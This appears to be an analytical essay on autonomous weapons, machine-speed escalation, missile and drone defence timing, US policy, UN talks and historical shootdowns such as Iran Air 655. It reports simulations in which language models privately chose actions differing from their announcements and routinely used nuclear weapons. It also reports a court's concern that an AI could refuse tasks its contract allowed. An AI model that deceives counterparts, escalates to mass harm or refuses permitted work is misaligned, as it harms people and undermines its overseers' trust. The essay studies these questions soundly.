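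US regulators later found that the crash began with a fund company's ordinary decision to have a program sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program based its rate of selling on the trading volume in the previous minute and ignored the price. Fast trading programs bought some of the contracts and passed them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. Prices collapsed within minutes. The futures exchange then automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

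This supports Scharre's point that programs can produce a result nobody wanted even when each follows its instructions. It also shows that a pause of a few seconds can break the cycle. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, markets afterwards introduced "circuit breakers" that temporarily halt trading in individual stocks, and military AI could use something similar. But CNAS (2018) quotes Scharre's warning that "battlefields lack these fail-safes".

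Markets can halt because every trade passes through an exchange, which can stop all traders at once and punish anyone who breaks its rules. Altmann and Sauer note that international politics has no such authority. A trading halt also treats everyone alike, but a ceasefire one minute into a battle favours whichever side has just fired. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the day's trades because their prices were absurd, but nobody can undo a missile strike.

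A country could build a circuit breaker into its own weapons. For instance, a swarm might stop after firing ten missiles and wait for an officer to allow more. This would limit the damage from a false alarm, but a rival that learned the number could trigger the pause with ten cheap decoys and attack during it. The country could keep the number secret, but then the limit would not reassure its rival.

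In other ways the comparison overstates the danger. Traders can move billions of dollars electronically, while a war needs fuel, ammunition and vehicles that take hours or days to arrive. A swarm that has fired all its missiles has to stop. In her summary of the interview, Rodriguez notes that logistics limit physical warfare but cyber warfare already moves at machine speed. A flash war is therefore most plausible in computer networks or between forces that are already armed and close together. It would probably be short and violent, and people would then have to decide whether to continue, perhaps with little idea of how it started.

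### RAND's wargame

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried out some of these ideas with human players in a wargame reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The researchers wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed could also make a conflict escalate at machine speed. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), lead researcher Yuna Wong describes the game's scenario, a future in which China dominates its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems.

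Wong says the machines in this game escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". The researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other without anyone caring, but people were killed too, and the first deaths made the conflict much more heated. RAND also reports that crewed systems may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate.

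Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to show resolve. A country might therefore speed up as a signal, even if it doesn't need the extra speed to fight. The opponent would have to notice and understand the change, which may be harder in reality than in a game. Altmann and Sauer point out that the difference between a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one could be a single box that an operator ticks on a screen. A rival that can't see the box may miss the signal, or may always assume the weapon is autonomous.

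RAND calls the report exploratory. One game can show that such escalation is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Without a matching game played at human speed, nobody can tell how much the machines contributed to the escalation. The players also knew they were in a game about AI, which may have encouraged them to use it boldly.

### Payne's nuclear crises

More recent simulations have replaced the human players with language models. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. As in the two-player game above, they moved simultaneously. Their 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program sometimes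 replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

Nuclear threats were routine, and each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nine of the games had no stated deadline and 12 had one. GPT-5.2's results differed most between the two groups. It lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of those with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of those with one.

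These deadlines limited the number of turns, not thinking time. A model could reason as much on the last turn as on the first, and the models wrote about 2,400 words of reasoning per turn on average. The simulations therefore test which actions models choose when a game is about to end, and can't show what happens when a person or machine has to decide in a hurry. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could explain part of the change.

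The results may also depend on the goals the designers gave the models. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe a few runs of their game about a border dispute. The models avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when that side had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. The analysts also let the models describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list, and they say they can't tell which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the form of the moves. Adding a limit on reasoning time would bring that experiment closer to testing the effect of tempo.

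### Do rivals react to each other's speed?

The simplest evidence of a reaction would be a country changing its rules or equipment after its rival became faster. American officers cite faster opponents as a reason to change. In Defense One's *It's Time to Wargame Against an AI-Enabled China* (2021), Lieutenant General Dennis Crall, who led the Pentagon's effort to connect its command networks, says an adversary will probably engage "faster than anything we've seen". He and another senior officer wanted training to reflect this. But Crall was responding to a forecast, and if Chinese officers make similar forecasts about the United States, both forces could speed up without either having seen the other do so.

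Some Chinese military writers expected combat to become too fast for human thinking to keep up, according to Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). Zhu Qichao and Long Kun (2019), of China's National University of Defense Technology, reviewed *Army of None*, Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, for a Chinese strategy journal. They say its central question is whether people should hand life-and-death decisions to machines, and they discuss its treatment of strategic stability. They call the book a useful reference but see limits in Scharre's position. Chinese military scholars therefore know the argument about flash war, but a book review doesn't show how fast Chinese forces plan to act or whether American plans influenced them.

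Spending by the United States and China is also weak evidence that either is reacting to the other. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) describes both as investing heavily in new technologies, including AI, to gain a military advantage. Each might do this because the technology looks useful, regardless of what the other does. Scharre rejects the phrase "arms race". He puts AI at roughly 1% of the US defense budget, and thinks the real competition is over which country's organisations can put it to use.

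CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* also provides evidence against a strong reaction to faster opponents. In its experimental crisis games in early 2023, players faced a rival great power whose level of AI varied at random. The differences had no observable effect on the players' strategy, and players generally tried to combine several tools, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. They were managing a crisis between governments, though, and a pilot or a ship's captain may be more sensitive to an opponent's speed.

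The war in Ukraine offers better evidence because both armies have had years to adapt. They have reacted quickly to new threats, but often by hiding or dispersing, and their best-known adaptations don't involve making decisions faster. After Ukraine received American HIMARS rocket launchers in 2022, Russian forces moved ammunition depots farther from the front and spread out their stocks. Both armies also camouflage their equipment. When jamming cut the radio links to drones, Russian and then Ukrainian units began to fly some of them on long fibre-optic cables. Gunners who leave soon after firing are a clearer case of forces speeding up in response to a faster opponent, although they aren't necessarily making decisions faster. Public accounts don't show that either army shortened its approval process because the other had done so.

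### Brakes and how to verify them

If rivals push each other to speed up, they could agree to slow down, or at least to talk. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline. A call takes minutes, so it could not stop two swarms from firing at each other, but it could help leaders explain an accident before either side ordered a second attack. A hotline also requires an opponent who will answer. Cronin, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Lead to War?*, worries about faster weapons in Korea partly because there is no military-to-military dialogue with the North.

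Countries could also agree to keep their swarms apart, or never to let autonomous weapons attack nuclear forces. Altmann and Sauer consider both and doubt that states would accept the loss of capability. Keeping forces apart would be easier to check, because radar can detect a violation whatever software the drones run. It would also allow time to respond, since drones that fly at 100 km/h need half an hour to reach ships 50 km away.

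Some restraint may be worthwhile even without an agreement. Breaking Defense reports on a wargame by CNAS and Stanford's Hoover Institution about how uncrewed aircraft and vessels could avoid collisions with Chinese ones. Participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused them, or accepted them and then cheated. Their conclusion is plausible for avoiding collisions, because a drone that keeps its distance in peacetime gives up little, but it is less plausible for weapons in battle, where the side that holds back may lose.

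Altmann and Sauer prefer a binding ban on weapons that decide by themselves whom to kill. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) argues that regulation is both difficult and necessary. Inspectors can't count autonomy the way they counted missiles during the Cold War, because it depends on software. No state would let a rival read that software, and a state could undo any changes made for an inspection minutes after it ended.

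Altmann and Sauer therefore suggest checking for violations afterwards. Each weapon would record the data it exchanged with its operators, including just before an attack. A sealed device would store the time of the attack and a short code calculated from the record. If another country suspected a violation, the owner would have to give the record to an international monitor in encrypted form. Any later change to the record would produce a different code.

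Such a system might deter cheating in a long war, but it would identify a violation only after the attack, and it relies on the owner to hand over the record. It would also need a definition of human control. Since an officer can approve a target in seconds, the treaty might set a minimum review time, which the records could confirm. But a country losing because its opponent acted faster would have a strong reason to break that rule.

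## Whether force protection requires weapons that select and attack on their own

A treaty that set a minimum review time for every attack would outlaw some defences that navies already have. The Phalanx gun fires at incoming missiles by itself, because a sailor who had to review each one would often act too late. Some officials conclude that armed forces can't protect their own people without autonomous weapons. They are right about a small class of attacks, but how far the argument applies to others depends on how much time the defender has, what the weapon shoots at, and what else could stop the attack.

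### The argument from speed

The argument centres on Bob Work's exception for things faster than human reactions. Work later became vice-chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise it. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission warned that people could not defend against drone swarms, missile attacks or AI-enabled cyberattacks without help from machines. It opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it saw no reliable way to verify one. It also held that forces could use such weapons lawfully if they were properly tested and a human commander or operator authorised their use.

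That warning alone doesn't show that weapons must attack without human approval, because help from a machine could mean software that sorts the radar contacts and proposes a response within a second, leaving an officer the remaining time to approve or reject it. A weapon that needs no approval becomes necessary only if that time is too short for the officer to decide.

In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, imagines the United States having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, which would fly at more than five times the speed of sound. He says a human operator might not be able to tell what the object was, and that letting a machine fire would carry little risk in space. His other example is a laser that shoots down drones by itself to protect a base full of sleeping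 soldiers. In an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), he described a swarm of hundreds of drones. He also said that Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, would need automation because nobody can station people in orbit to aim its weapons.

The Pentagon has since extended this reasoning beyond defence. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg story, a targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 states that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require" completely autonomous systems. The doctrine covers all US military targeting, including targets that forces could take days to consider. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That seems to conflict with the use of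 Phalanx, unless the official meant only newer software.

### How many seconds a defender has

Some anti-ship missiles fly just above the waves so that the curve of the Earth hides them. A radar can first detect one at a distance of roughly 4.12 × (√*h* + √*m*) kilometres, where *h* is the height of the radar and *m* the height of the missile, both in metres. A radar 20 metres up detects a missile flying at five metres from about 28 km away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile takes about 92 seconds to arrive, and at 900 metres per second it takes about 31 seconds.

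If ten missiles arrive together and an operator needs 15 seconds to approve each shot, one operator would need 150 seconds to approve all ten. In the 92 seconds available, that operator could approve only six, and at least four missiles would get through. Three operators would finish in 60 seconds, since none would handle more than four missiles, leaving 32 seconds for the last interceptors to launch and reach their targets. With the faster missiles, even five operators would use 30 of the 31 seconds available. A useful margin would require ten operators, one for each missile, and they would have to avoid approving two shots at the same missile.

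An officer can save more time by approving fire against the ten missiles as a group. One 15-second decision leaves 77 seconds in the slower attack and 16 in the faster one. The officer still makes the decision, but has only those 15 seconds to check all ten objects, so a friendly aircraft among them would get little attention.

The captain can also authorise fire before any missile appears. For example, the captain might allow the ship's guns, for the next six hours, to fire at anything that approaches below 50 metres and faster than 200 metres per second. This is a bounded defensive mode, in which the weapon is autonomous and an operator is on the loop. Much of the human judgement goes into setting the limits, which here would exclude a helicopter because it is too slow and a cruising airliner because it is too high.

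Some attacks are too fast to stop without a weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres at 300 metres per second arrives in a third of a second. A person needs most of that time to press a button after seeing a flash, so a vehicle crew that wants to shoot the grenade down has to switch on an automatic defence beforehand.

Michael's 90 seconds are long by comparison, and would allow an officer with a trustworthy display to give a group approval. His argument about decoys is stronger, because software might have to tell a real warhead from a fake one, and an officer who could see only the software's answer would add little by approving it. But he is too quick to call a machine's shot in space low-risk. A shield that attacks rockets soon after launch could mistake a test or a satellite launch for an attack, and shooting down a rival's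 rocket in a crisis might start the war the shield was built to prevent.

In the sleeping-base example, 100 drones approach at 40 metres per second, a radar detects them at 5 km, and a laser needs three seconds to destroy each one. The drones arrive 125 seconds after detection. The laser would destroy 41 if it fired without human approval. It would destroy 38 if an officer first spent ten seconds approving fire on the whole swarm. Buying two more lasers would help far more, because three could destroy all 100 even with the ten-second delay. The table is based on one operator, who takes 15 seconds to approve a shot at a missile and five seconds to approve one at a drone.

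| Attack | Warning | Approving each shot | Approving the group | Mode activated beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten missiles at 300 m/s | 92 seconds | Six approvals at most | 77 seconds left to respond | 92 seconds to respond |
| Ten missiles at 900 m/s | 31 seconds | Two approvals at most | 16 seconds left to respond | 31 seconds to respond |
| Grenade from 100 m | 0.33 seconds | Impossible | Impossible | 0.33 seconds to respond |
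| 100 drones, one laser | 125 seconds | 24 drones destroyed | 38 drones destroyed | 41 drones destroyed |

Michael's soldiers are asleep, though, and if nobody is on watch, the ten seconds become several minutes. A base could solve that with a night shift, which it would need anyway if it wanted somebody on the loop to stop the laser when a medical helicopter came in to land.

### People, roaming weapons and other ways to gain time

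These calculations justify automatic fire at objects in flight, but they are a much weaker argument for automatic fire at people. A vehicle has a third of a second to stop a grenade, but the man who fired it needs several seconds to reload. The crew can use that time to find him and see who else is in the building, so speed is no reason to let the same machine fire back at him on its own.

Attackers on foot are slower still, and need a minute to run 300 metres at five metres per second. A car is a harder case, because it may hold a bomb or a frightened family, and at 20 metres per second it reaches a checkpoint 500 metres away in 25 seconds. But soldiers can lay concrete blocks that force drivers to weave between them at five metres per second, which gives the soldiers 100 seconds instead. Cars, like aircraft, also blur the distinction between objects and people, because an attack on the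 object can kill the people inside. Patriot batteries killed aircrew in 2003 after misidentifying their jets.

Where the weapon operates also matters. A ship's gun covers a few kilometres around a known position and fires at what comes towards it, and the captain has a fair idea of what else is nearby. A drone that searches a valley for an hour will meet things nobody foresaw. If it has to wait for its operator's answer, it may lose a target, but usually nobody on its own side dies. The delay can still cause deaths if the target is, for example, a rocket launcher about to fire on friendly troops. But if force protection includes destroying anything that might later hurt one's own soldiers, it covers nearly every attack in a war and is no longer a special case.

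Defenders can also gain time by raising their radar. A radar carried to 1,000 metres by a helicopter or balloon would detect the same low missile from about 140 km, which gives 465 seconds at the slower speed and 155 at the faster. One operator could then approve shots at all ten slower missiles individually with five minutes to spare. Decoys can draw missiles away without destroying anything, so launching them automatically raises fewer objections. Armour lets a vehicle survive some hits that its crew had no time to prevent.

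These alternatives have drawbacks. A navy needs several helicopters to keep one in the air around the clock, armour makes vehicles heavier, and designers can build missiles that recognise decoys. A captain without those helicopters still needs the automatic mode. But a government that has chosen not to pay for the alternatives can't call autonomy unavoidable.

A commander can also limit how long the automatic mode stays on. Suppose an automatic defence fires at something harmless once in every 10,000 hours of use (an invented rate). Left on for a 90-day deployment, it would do so about once in five deployments. Switched on only for the 40 most dangerous hours, it would do so once in 250 deployments. This works only if the crew knows which hours are dangerous, and an opponent planning a surprise attack will try to keep the crew from knowing.

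### Drone swarms and jammed links

Drones give more warning than missiles but are harder to identify with a fixed rule. A missile's speed distinguishes it from almost everything else in the sky, whereas a drone at 40 metres per second moves much like a light aircraft, a helicopter or one of the defender's own drones. The limits that made the ship's defensive mode safe would prevent it from firing at drones, and looser limits would endanger friendly aircraft.

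A base can make it easier to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by keeping its own aircraft away. If the commander bans all flights within three kilometres overnight, anything small that enters is probably hostile, and the base depends much less on recognition software. Such a ban would be harder to enforce beside a city airport. Having an officer approve fire on each swarm as a group also suits the slower pace of drone attacks. But an enemy that sends a few drones every ten minutes until dawn will wear that officer down, which makes an automatic mode easier to justify in the fifth hour than in the first.

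Jamming can cut a remote operator's connection to a weapon even when the operator has plenty of time to decide. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can operate where radio control fails. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, although that description relies on Ukrainian intelligence, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons.

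Ukraine handled the same difficulty differently in Operation Spiderweb, its attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. As Just Security describes it, operators picked the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight and complete the attack if they lost the signal. An army that faces jamming therefore doesn't always have to let its drones choose their targets. But the targets in that attack were parked bombers, which don't move. Just Security also gives a hypothetical example of a swarm sent against a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. At 30 km/h, each could be 10 km away, somewhere in an area of more than 300 square kilometres, and any tank the swarm finds there may not be one the commander approved.

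Few cases in which jamming cuts the link between a weapon and its operator concern force protection. A ship's gun is connected by cable to an operator on board, so jamming doesn't affect it. Jamming can cut off uncrewed weapons, but losing one usually means losing money and perhaps missing a target. The exception is an uncrewed boat or drone that shields a crewed ship or convoy, because losing it exposes people. The defenders could activate it in advance, within limits, as they would a gun on deck.

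### What Directive 3000.09 allows

US policy accepted the narrow version of the argument long before the current dispute. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, lets autonomous weapons under human supervision select and engage targets to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapons must be defending a crewed base from a fixed position, or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft from on board, and they may not select humans as targets. Critics of the broader argument ask for similar limits.

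The provision only exempts such weapons from an extra review, though people often read it as a ban on all others. The Pentagon can develop other kinds if the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries approve them, once before formal development and again before forces receive them. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary can waive that review, except for the legal part. All the weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the directive does not define. Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not choose new targets if it loses contact, for example because of jamming.

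A revision in January 2023 kept the local-defence provision but restricted it to "materiel" targets, which has much the same effect as excluding human targets. The larger change was a new exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. This makes sense for a navy that is buying uncrewed vessels, but the exemption is less clearly justified by saving lives, because there may be nobody on board. It also relies on a supervisor who may be far away and unable to communicate with the weapon during an attack.

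Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors would not fit the 2012 wording for local defence, because they would protect a country rather than a base or the platform that carries them. To let them fire without human approval, the Pentagon would need its senior officials to agree, which is much easier to get than a change in the law.

Forces often allow weapons less autonomy than the technology makes possible. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drone can carry out an entire mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Just Security interprets the directive as not currently authorising any fully autonomous offensive weapon, but notes that the Pentagon has never said directly that it has none in use.

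The text may be about to change again. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to issue an update within 90 days and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and no new text had been publicly reported by late November. One may still exist, since the Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. An update would be most useful if it defined how narrowly an operator must specify a group of targets, because permission to attack "these ten missiles" is much narrower than permission to attack "any tank in this valley".

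### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Michael used his missile and drone examples in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Michael thinks the government, not individual companies, should have the final say.

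In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and that partly autonomous ones, like those in Ukraine, are vital. He objects to using today's leading AI systems to power fully autonomous weapons because the systems are not reliable enough and the necessary safeguards don't exist yet. He says Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon did not accept. He adds that, to the company's knowledge, the two restrictions had not hindered the military's use of its models.

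Michael and Anthropic dispute what happened in the negotiations. On the podcast covered by SecurityWeek, Michael said that Anthropic agreed to exceptions for the hypersonic missile and the drone swarm, and that he rejected this approach because he couldn't predict every use for the next 20 years. In the Pirate Wires interview, he says the company's negotiators told him only that the missile might be an exception, but that he should call them each time he needed one. Anthropic has called that account "patently false", according to Semafor reporting cited by Pirate Wires. Michael replied that 20 people in the room could confirm it.

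If Michael is right that Anthropic offered the exceptions, the two sides disagreed about who would decide the next case and about uses nobody had described yet, not about missiles and sleeping soldiers. The examples don't settle that dispute or show that a defence needs a general-purpose language model. Phalanx was in service decades before such models existed, and ships would keep their defences if a company withheld its chatbot from autonomous weapons. Golden Dome might need newer AI to recognise decoys, but a program built and tested for that task would be the more obvious choice.

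The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, which bars contractors from using its products in defence work. A federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, as TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports. But in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks its contract allowed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably grant one. None of the rulings depends on whether force protection requires autonomous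 weapons.

Whatever the courts decide, the June memorandum makes such restrictions harder to keep. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reports that the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The limits on autonomous weapons would then come from the law and the Pentagon's directive. Michael Horowitz argues in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that these already require human responsibility for any use of force, whether with a bow and arrow or an autonomous system. That requirement establishes who is answerable after an attack, but it doesn't make an unreliable weapon more likely to hit the right target.

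### The ICRC's position and the UN talks

In May 2021 the ICRC proposed international limits that would leave most of the defences described here lawful. It asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict well enough. It proposed restricting the rest, for example by limiting them to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles and tanks, and to places where no civilians are present. States could also limit the area, duration and scale of use, and require a human supervisor who can step in and switch the weapon off.

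A warship in the open sea that switches on its guns for six hours to stop incoming missiles would meet these conditions fairly easily. A base in a city would find this harder, because debris from the drones it shot down could fall on houses. The V2U would probably not meet them if it does search for its own targets in areas where civilians live. The proposal is stricter than the Pentagon's directive mainly because it would make binding the requirements that US officials can now waive.

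States have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted them to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November, the parties failed to agree even to start negotiating one.

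Instead they gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding text was still possible. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call to ban unpredictable weapons and those that target people. It added that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

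About 100 countries at the UN talks wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, although its forces face jamming and drone attacks every day. Evidently, a government that badly needs automatic defences can still be willing to accept rules on autonomous weapons.

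The need to stop missiles is a weak reason to reject a treaty like the one the ICRC proposes, because such a treaty would permit missile defences. A government could still object that nobody can verify compliance, or that the treaty would prohibit the attacks on other targets envisaged in the April doctrine. The experts will have to address both objections in their draft, and when they report in 2028, a single party will again be able to block the result.

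## What automated air and missile defences have done in combat

Air and missile defences have the longest combat record of automation under time pressure. They have stopped missiles seconds before impact but have also shot down friendly aircraft. In the best-known case, a crew destroyed an airliner that its computer was tracking correctly.

### Iran Air 655

In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby and never fired. US captains in the Gulf then received revised rules emphasizing that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing.

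On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield military jets also used. The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that can track many aircraft at once. Two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner seven minutes after the ship's radar detected it, killing all 290 people on board.

Captain Will Rogers, not the Aegis system, made the decision to fire, and the operator who launched the missiles first asked for verbal confirmation. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and spent much of that time on the gunboats. The ship's data tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily at about 380 knots and transmitting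 a civilian identification code, but the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

The first mistake concerned the identification code. An operator selected Flight 655 as it left the airfield, but his equipment kept querying the area at the airfield as the aircraft's symbol moved across his screen. A military aircraft on the ground probably answered, and he announced an F-14. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The crew had airline schedules, but the flight was 27 minutes late. Cox (2018), director of the US Navy's history office, says in *The Fog of War* that the dark room and a difference in time zones added to the confusion.

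When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, another operator began to report that it was descending. Rogers's large screens couldn't display altitude. His adviser on air threats had the correct figure on a small readout in front of him, but passed on the report without checking it. Several crew members later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the airliner was at almost 13,000 feet when the first missile left the ship. It fell through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

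Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain how the crew had seen something so different from the recorded data. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening unconsciously distort the evidence to fit their belief. Cox offers another explanation. Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. In his account, Rogers asked about 4474, meaning the airliner, and received accurate information about the jet. The tapes show a track with that number more than 100 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew reported for the airliner. The official opinions do not adopt this explanation, but if Cox is right, the software's handling of track numbers contributed to the mistake.

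Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. He also found no negligence. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, censured the air-threat adviser in a letter and thought the adviser's last report, of a rapid descent, might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that the altitude alone had led Rogers to fire, and the defense secretary had the censure withdrawn.

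Neither better sensors and computers nor human approval prevented the mistake, because the crew believed their own account of events over the correct data. An automatic mode might not have fired on the airliner if it had taken into account that the plane was climbing, but Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. A rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached and ignored warnings would also have led to the destruction of Flight 655.

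Rogers did use some of his time well. His adviser wanted to fire at 20 nautical miles, but Rogers waited until the aircraft was about ten away. This gave him roughly another minute and a half, though nobody used it to check the aircraft's altitude. Some of the pressure was avoidable. According to Cox, Rogers had headed back towards the gunboats at full speed after they fired near his helicopter, and had entered Iranian waters against standing orders. During the battle, a gun jammed, and the ship turned hard to aim another, which threw equipment around the control room.

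The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft with less advanced equipment. Its captain, David Carlson, saw that the aircraft was climbing, sent out no signals typical of a fighter and did not react when he pointed a missile radar at it. He correctly concluded that it was an airliner, though his task was easier because he was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading for his ship. He did not pass on his assessment to Vincennes because he assumed that its more advanced system gave its crew a better picture.

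### The Navy's research on stress

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report that experienced teams in a simulator made mistakes much like those on Vincennes. They mixed up track numbers, remembered a climbing aircraft as a descending one, and kept their first assessment of a threat after new information contradicted it.

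The researchers then designed a display for the captain and the officer who directs the ship's weapons. They chose to rearrange information the ship already had rather than have software filter it heavily or make decisions. An arrow showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and a graph traced its height and distance over time. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment and the assumptions behind it. For example, an officer who believed an aircraft was attacking would see that this assumed it was carrying a weapon nobody had detected.

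Eight expert teams tested an earlier version of the display. Each team handled two scenarios with it and two without, in a varied order. Every scenario had many ambiguous contacts and little time. With the display, the teams needed fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. Observers who checked once a minute found the officers looking at the display 66% of the time.

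This is some of the best evidence that a tool can relieve overload without taking over the decision. It also fits the finding by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman that software does less harm when it organises information than when it recommends an action. But the designers tested their own product in a simulator and could not tell which panels helped. None of the three main measures that improved counted wrongful shots. A captain who acts faster against real threats could also act faster against an airliner, although the altitude arrow should make that less likely.

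The programme also worked on training. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith describe plans to study training and displays together in the programme's last phase. That was sensible because the adviser on Vincennes had the right number in front of him and needed the habit of checking it.

### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system raised a different problem, because in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft would be in the way. Patriot's first users had orders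 not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the battery to defend itself. Operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review, so a wrong classification can look as definite as a right one. A British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and that its training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

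After the first loss, commanders tried to add a human check. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The battalion's officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor homed in on the F/A-18.

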